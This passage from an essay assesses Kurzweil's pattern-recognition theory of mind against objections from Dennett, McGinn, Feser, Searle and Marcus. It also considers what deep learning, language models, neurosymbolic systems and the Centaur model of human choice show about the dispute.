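The best-known defence of talking about brain parts as if they were little people, or homunculi, is in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 book *Brainstorms*. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes the main passages in order to attack them. Dennett starts from the way programmers divide a hard task, such as understanding a sentence, among imaginary workers. They then divide each worker's job among several stupider workers. Eventually the jobs are so simple (picking the larger of two numbers, say) that a machine can do them, and no little people are left. The explanation regresses forever only if each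 homunculus is as clever as the person it is supposed to explain.

Suppose, for illustration, that Kurzweil's recognizer for a capital A gives a weight of 0.4 to the crossbar and 0.3 to each slanting line, and fires when the total reaches 0.65. The crossbar and one slanting line add up to 0.7, so the recognizer fires even though a line is missing. The two slanting lines without the crossbar add up to 0.6, so it does not fire. If the letters that follow are PPLE, and a signal from the "apple" recognizer lowers the threshold to 0.55, the two slanting lines are enough. In Kurzweil's terms, the module expected an A and recognized a damaged one, but it only added three numbers and compared the total with a fourth.

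Nizami objects that even Dennett's stupidest homunculus has to say yes or no, which means making a decision, something whole people do. He adds that a homunculus is by definition as capable as the one that contains it. But this definition rules out Dennett's proposal without refuting it, and a circuit can compare two voltages with no decision-maker inside. Nizami also quotes a better objection from the philosopher Joseph Margolis, that Dennett has to show that the abilities of the whole person divide up "without remainder" into those of the parts. A working program shows that stupid parts can produce clever behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether they also produce understanding.

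### Removing the word

The arithmetic suggests a simple test of McGinn's argument, which is to replace "recognizes" throughout Kurzweil's theory with "fires selectively in response to".

Most of the theory survives, including its claims about hierarchy, uniform modules and learning. These claims may be wrong for other reasons, but they no longer attribute anything to neurons that McGinn would reject. He accepts that the brain is the mechanism that enables people to think, and Kurzweil's theory would be a theory of that mechanism.

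The objection weakens Kurzweil's claim about machines more. It is much easier to believe that a machine has a mind if its 300 million parts are called recognizers than if they are said to fire selectively, partly because recognizing is something minds do. A smoke alarm responds selectively to smoke, and nobody thinks it has even part of a mind. Kurzweil may still be right that enough such parts in the right arrangement would think, but he needs a separate argument for this. Inferring it from the word "recognizer" is the kind of step Bennett and Hacker warned about.

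The replacement also loses the difference between correct and incorrect recognition. A reader who takes a smudged F for an E has made a mistake. If a group of neurons fires for E's and for some smudged F's, its response to the F's counts as an error only if we specify what the neurons were supposed to respond to.

The American philosopher Edward Feser raised a related problem in *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in First Things. He asked whether a module that responds to the letters PEAR represents the fruit, the word, or any set of shapes that looks like the word. He argued that tracing the module's causes and effects can't answer this, because any system of physical processes can be interpreted in more than one way.

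Many philosophers would answer that a part's history can settle what it is for. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though nobody assigned it the job, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Similarly, if a child's brain kept certain connections because they helped the child read E's, those connections fail when they fire for an F. This gives Kurzweil a standard of error that doesn't depend on an observer. It is less clear that this standard could separate the fruit from the word in every case, and philosophers still disagree about how much the approach can explain.

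Feser mainly argued that Kurzweil confuses images with concepts. An image of a triangle must be equilateral, isosceles or scalene, but the concept applies to every triangle. He thought pattern recognizers could produce only images. That seems wrong, or at least too quick, because a circuit that fires for any closed figure with three straight sides responds to all three kinds without containing a picture of any. His question about PEAR is harder to answer because it also applies to such a circuit.

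### Kurzweil's answers to Searle

Long before McGinn's review, Kurzweil had debated much of this with the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle had asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules the man passes back answers a native speaker might give, though he still understands no Chinese. Since the man does everything a computer would do, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

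Searle used this argument against Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. He added that simulating something doesn't reproduce it, so we should no more expect a simulated brain to be conscious than expect a perfect computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza. He also argued that computation exists in a machine only relative to people who interpret it, while the machine's electrical changes occur whether or not anyone interprets them. McGinn is close to Searle on this last point. In a letter to the Review, McGinn (2014) endorsed Searle's distinction between information that exists independently of an observer and information that an observer projects.

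Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books on 20 May 1999. He argued that the man in the room is only the central processor, a small part of a larger system, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He compared the man to a brain cell: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do."

This sentence is very close to what McGinn would write 14 years later. Kurzweil evidently didn't believe that individual neurons understand language, and it would be uncharitable to read his "recognizers" as little people who do. The sentence also shows where the two men disagree. Both think that a person understands and a neuron doesn't, but Kurzweil thinks the person understands because of how the parts are organized, so a machine with equivalent organization would understand too. McGinn's homunculus argument is about the parts and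 barely addresses this claim about organization.

Searle did address it. He answered that the man can't get from the symbols to what they mean, and that adding the rule book and the notes gives the whole system no better way of doing so. Kurzweil had said that he wanted a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, not a simulation, but Searle found the phrase ambiguous. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person if the function is to produce correct sums, but not if the function is to have the conscious thoughts that accompany adding. Searle thought that a machine made of other materials could be conscious if it had the brain's power to cause consciousness, but that shuffling symbols doesn't guarantee that power.

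In excerpts that Angelica (2001) posted before their publication in a book, Kurzweil later argued that Searle's reasoning implies that the human brain has no understanding either. He uses the same argument in *How to Create a Mind* to answer the charge that IBM's Watson only manipulates symbols, saying that the brain, too, is just doing hierarchical statistical analysis. Murphy (2015) remarks that Kurzweil complains in the book about critics who don't respond to what he actually wrote, and that one could make the same complaint about his case against Searle.

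The answer about Watson has some force. If brains understand, and brains do nothing but statistical analysis, then Watson's use of statistical analysis can't show that it understands nothing. But the second premise is more or less the PRTM itself, so the answer will persuade only those who already accept the theory. It also shows at most that systems that do statistical analysis can understand, not which of them do. McGinn would reject the first premise too, since he thinks that people understand things and brains don't. Kurzweil could avoid that objection by saying that people understand, but he would still have to show that statistical analysis is all their brains do.

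## What deep learning since 2012 shows about the dispute

Marcus also made a claim about engineering that later work has tested more directly than anything he wrote about psychology. In *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, he said that no existing hierarchical pattern recognizer worked very well outside narrow tasks such as reading handwritten zip codes. He concluded that such systems "still stink" and could not come close to understanding natural language or anything else that requires complex inference.

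### The cat detector

His main example was a neural network from Google that had made the news that summer. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained it for three days on 16,000 processor cores, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, as described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. The frames were unlabelled, and the network learned by compressing each image and reconstructing it from the compressed version. The team then tested its neurons one at a time on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The best neuron for cats scored about 75% on a test with a similar proportion of cats.

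Marcus wrote that the system's score fell to a "dismal" 15.8% on a larger sample of 20,000 categories. That figure comes from a different and much harder task. Le and colleagues added classifiers to the network, trained it further on labelled photographs from ImageNet, and had it choose one label out of about 22,000. Random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time, and the previous best result was 9.3%. Marcus mentioned neither number. He was right that a machine that is wrong five times out of six doesn't see as people do, but the score was 70% higher than the previous best and didn't justify dismissing the method.

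AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, gave a better reason for optimism a few weeks before his review. It was an early success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks by adjusting all their connection strengths to reduce error on data. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a score of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Unlike Google's 15.8%, these scores are error rates. The contest also had only 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, that with a single guess the network was wrong 37.5% of the time on the 2010 contest's images.

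Both teams also used a 2009 version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, which allows a fairer comparison. Google's network classified 19.2% of images correctly, and a slightly enlarged AlexNet classified 32.6% correctly. AlexNet applies each feature detector across the whole image, much as the neocognitron does. The breakthrough therefore came from a descendant of the neocognitron, the 1980 model that Marcus had used to show that Kurzweil's idea was old.

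Marcus wrote about deep learning in The New Yorker ten days after his review of Kurzweil's book. He granted that Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, had built a better ladder, but said that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

### Language and mathematics in 2026

Current language models hold long conversations, translate, and write working programs. Marcus can still deny that they "actually" understand language, and no performance would force him to concede that they do. Complex inference is easier to judge than understanding, because we can check whether a mathematical proof is valid.

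In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, a square grid about 2*n*, and a carefully scaled grid slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed δ above zero, the model's construction has at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

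The scaled grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. The model's argument is complex inference by any ordinary standard. It replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, then uses results from algebraic number theory to prove that the systems it needs exist. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, verified the argument and wrote a shorter version.

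In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" but complained that nobody knew how many attempts had failed. OpenAI did publish its models' success rates on this problem with different amounts of computation, but it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and didn't say how many remained unsolved.

A bigger result followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

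### Whether these are the machines Marcus meant

Marcus thinks the field has adopted the approach he has recommended for three decades, neurosymbolic systems, which combine a trained neural network with explicit symbols, rules, search or program code. In July 2025, he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading models had become neurosymbolic without their makers admitting it. GPT-2, a 2019 model, was purely a neural network, whereas OpenAI's o3 can write a Python program, run it and use the output.

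He gave examples of the difference this makes. When ChatGPT drew a small crossword without running code, it listed REACT as a down word, though the grid spelled RCRCT. With code, o3 built correct grids quickly. Researchers at Apple had found that models without code failed at the eight-ring Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. Solving it takes 255 moves, and one mistake spoils the solution, but a program of a few lines can list the moves for any number of rings. Another group got much better results by letting models write such a program.

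In April 2026, Marcus discussed the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, consisting largely of if-then rules. He took this as proof that Anthropic didn't trust a neural network alone, and called it a "massive vindication".

This stretches the word "neurosymbolic" too far. Almost all software contains if-then rules, including the software that trained AlexNet, so by this standard hardly any system has ever been purely neural. Marcus had complained that almost anything a creature does could count as hierarchical pattern recognition, and his own term is now similarly broad.

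It is more useful to ask how much the model and the control program each contribute. In 2025 the academic team behind SWE-agent released a coding agent whose control program has only about 100 lines. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, it fixed about 65% of the real software bugs in a standard test. GPT-2 could not come close to that score, even with Claude Code's more elaborate control program. But the short program still lets the model run code and read the error messages, so Marcus's point about calling code holds up better than his point about if-then rules.

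The mathematical results also offer some support to both sides. OpenAI says that its model was general-purpose, and that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies. In an email that Marcus published, the computer scientist Cal Newport said the lack of intricate scaffolding was the most important technical news. The model reasoned by writing out a long chain of steps, which gave it something like a working memory. The Riemann proof supports Marcus's view more, because nobody could trust its 17 million lines without a symbolic checker. But a checker only establishes whether each step follows, and Alpöge and Claude still had to find the proof.

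Some prominent researchers reject the hybrid approach. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake", and reports that Yann LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. Sutton was defending his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The essay named two such methods, learning and search. Marcus counts search as a symbolic technique, so the dispute is partly about which side can take credit for it.

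Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and say that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Neuro-symbolic hybrids have clear advantages on some well-defined tasks. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes one that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its neural rival, but he notes that it was built for a single purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea". His more recent criticism is mostly about money. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that the models cost too much and are too unreliable to justify the trillions that investors are spending. That could be true, but it is a very different claim from saying that the models cannot do complex inference.

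Marcus could make a stronger argument from what happens inside the networks. In Kurzweil's hierarchy, a recognizer takes its input mainly from the parts of its own pattern, as a word recognizer does from letters. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each word in a transformer can draw on any earlier word, and the network works out afresh for every sentence how much weight to give each one. Take the sentence "Anna thanked Tom because he had helped." Suppose, for illustration, that the network scores "Tom" at 3 and "Anna" at 1 as matches for "he", and ignore the other words. It then turns the scores into weights:

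weight of "Tom" = e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88

"He" behaves here rather like a variable that the network fills in with "Tom", and Marcus had long argued that a mind needs variables. In this respect the successful machines differ from the ones he criticized in 2012. But the network learned the rule for "he" from text, without anyone programming it, by using the same kind of layer repeatedly. Marcus had not expected that approach to achieve so much.

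### Kurzweil's recipe, part by part

Kurzweil was right about the general direction but wrong about most of the methods. He expected a machine to learn language from large amounts of text, in layers built by repeating one kind of unit. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers of essentially the same design that differ mainly in what they have learned.

However, the units are not pattern recognizers in Kurzweil's sense. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic examined a small language model and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They found cleaner patterns in combinations of neurons. The model had spread the patterns it learned across many shared neurons, whereas in Kurzweil's theory each pattern has its own modules.

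Hidden Markov models, Kurzweil's preferred technique, were replaced by neural networks even in speech recognition. One reason is that such a model retains information about the past only in its current state, so a model with *N* states can carry at most log₂(*N*) bits forward. To keep track of 30 independent yes-or-no facts about a conversation, it would need 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. A neural network can in principle do it with 30 units, each on or off. Arranging the states in a hierarchy makes them easier to learn, but a hierarchy of fixed depth is equivalent to one large flat model and has the same limit.

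Genetic algorithms didn't become the main method either. A genetic algorithm gives each candidate system a single score, which is little help in deciding what settings to change. Deep learning uses backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each connection strength would affect the error, so the program can adjust billions of connections at once. Engineers still use evolutionary search for some jobs, such as improving computer code, but they don't train large language models that way.

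Kurzweil's advice to learn one level at a time was reasonable when he gave it, because Hinton's group had revived interest in deep networks in 2006 by training them layer by layer. But Le and colleagues and the AlexNet team both trained all their layers together. With more data and better training techniques, engineers mostly stopped needing the layer-by-layer stage.

Kurzweil's ideas about codified knowledge held up better. In March 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, almost exactly the combination he had proposed. His digital mind was neurosymbolic by Marcus's definition, so on this point his advice to engineers was much closer to Marcus's than Marcus's review suggests.

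Kurzweil's recipe for a mind includes a separate "critical thinking module". Current reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes without one, using the same network that produces the reasoning. Developers encourage this by rewarding correct final answers during training. This favours Kurzweil's theory of a single mechanism over his recipe.

### What Kurzweil built at Google

Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012 to work on language understanding, with far more data and computing power than his own companies had. In 2017 his team published a new version of Smart Reply, the feature that suggests short answers to emails. One neural network turns the incoming message into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each possible reply. The program multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results to get a score *S*. During training, the networks learn to score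 the reply a person actually sent above the replies to other messages in the same batch:

P(reply | message) ≈ e^S(message, reply) / sum of e^S(message, other) over all replies in the batch

The team presented its work as an application of Kurzweil's hierarchical view of language, but the work used deep learning, without hidden Markov models or a genetic algorithm.

The Universal Sentence Encoder, which the team released in 2018, turns a sentence into 512 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. One version is a transformer. Another, which needs less computation, averages the numbers for single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then passes the average through a neural network. Averaging discards most of the word order, which is surprising in Kurzweil's work because he thinks the brain stores everything as sequences. But it worked well enough for many purposes,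 and he was evidently willing to use it.

Kurzweil didn't abandon the theory. In Martin Ford's interview book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he still described the neocortex much as he had in 2012, and he contrasted people's ability to learn from a few examples with the enormous number deep networks need. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he presents deep learning as a way to recreate the powers of the neocortex and keeps 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He would have been more informative if he had said which parts of the 2012 theory the new methods counted against.

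### From machines to people

The success of deep learning shows that layered learning can do a great deal, but not that people's brains work the same way. There is some evidence of similarity in vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognizing objects, the better its upper layers predicted the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. But there are also differences. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant in 2019, people saw a cat, while standard networks usually answered "elephant".

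Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second, or roughly 6 × 10²² over the first 20 years of life. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, some 600 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The model also learned from around 15 trillion word fragments, whereas a 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Either Kurzweil's estimate is far too low, or people start with useful structure or better learning rules that these networks lack. Marcus has long argued that people are born with more structure than most neural networks have.

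In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published in Nature something close to the behavioural test Marcus had wanted. They further trained a Llama model with 70 billion connection strengths on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They called the result Centaur and tested it on data from participants they had left out of the training.

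The team scored each model by its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choice a person actually made. Centaur's loss was about 0.44, compared with about 0.56 for the specialized models psychologists had built for the individual tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^(−0.44)), and the specialized models about 57% (e^(−0.56)). Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

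Critics doubt that Centaur's ability to predict people's choices makes it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and that it would give a reaction time of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced some tasks' instructions with an order to choose option A, and found that Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on statistical clues in the transcripts instead of using the instructions as a person would.

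Binz and colleagues did use Centaur to help explain some behavior. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple, explicit model missed. They used these choices to revise the explicit model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This is a promising way to do psychology, but the explanation comes from the explicit model.

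Centaur offers little support for the PRTM in particular. It is a transformer that was trained on a vast amount of human writing and then directly on human choices, so it would probably predict those choices fairly well whether or not the neocortex consists of uniform recognizers. With suitable data, it might also predict who leaves a tip in a strange town, but Marcus wanted to know why people do so.

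AI performance can bear on McGinn's argument that recognition leaves out most of mental life, but not on his argument about neurons. Language models learn to predict the next word from patterns in the words before it, and the same training lets them produce arguments as well as classify them. That weakens the idea that a mechanism for learning patterns is limited to perception, although it doesn't show that all reasoning is recognition. It also doesn't affect his point about pain, itches and moods, since no test score shows that a machine has them. If McGinn is right about neurons, a single artificial neuron recognizes nothing, whatever the whole system achieves.
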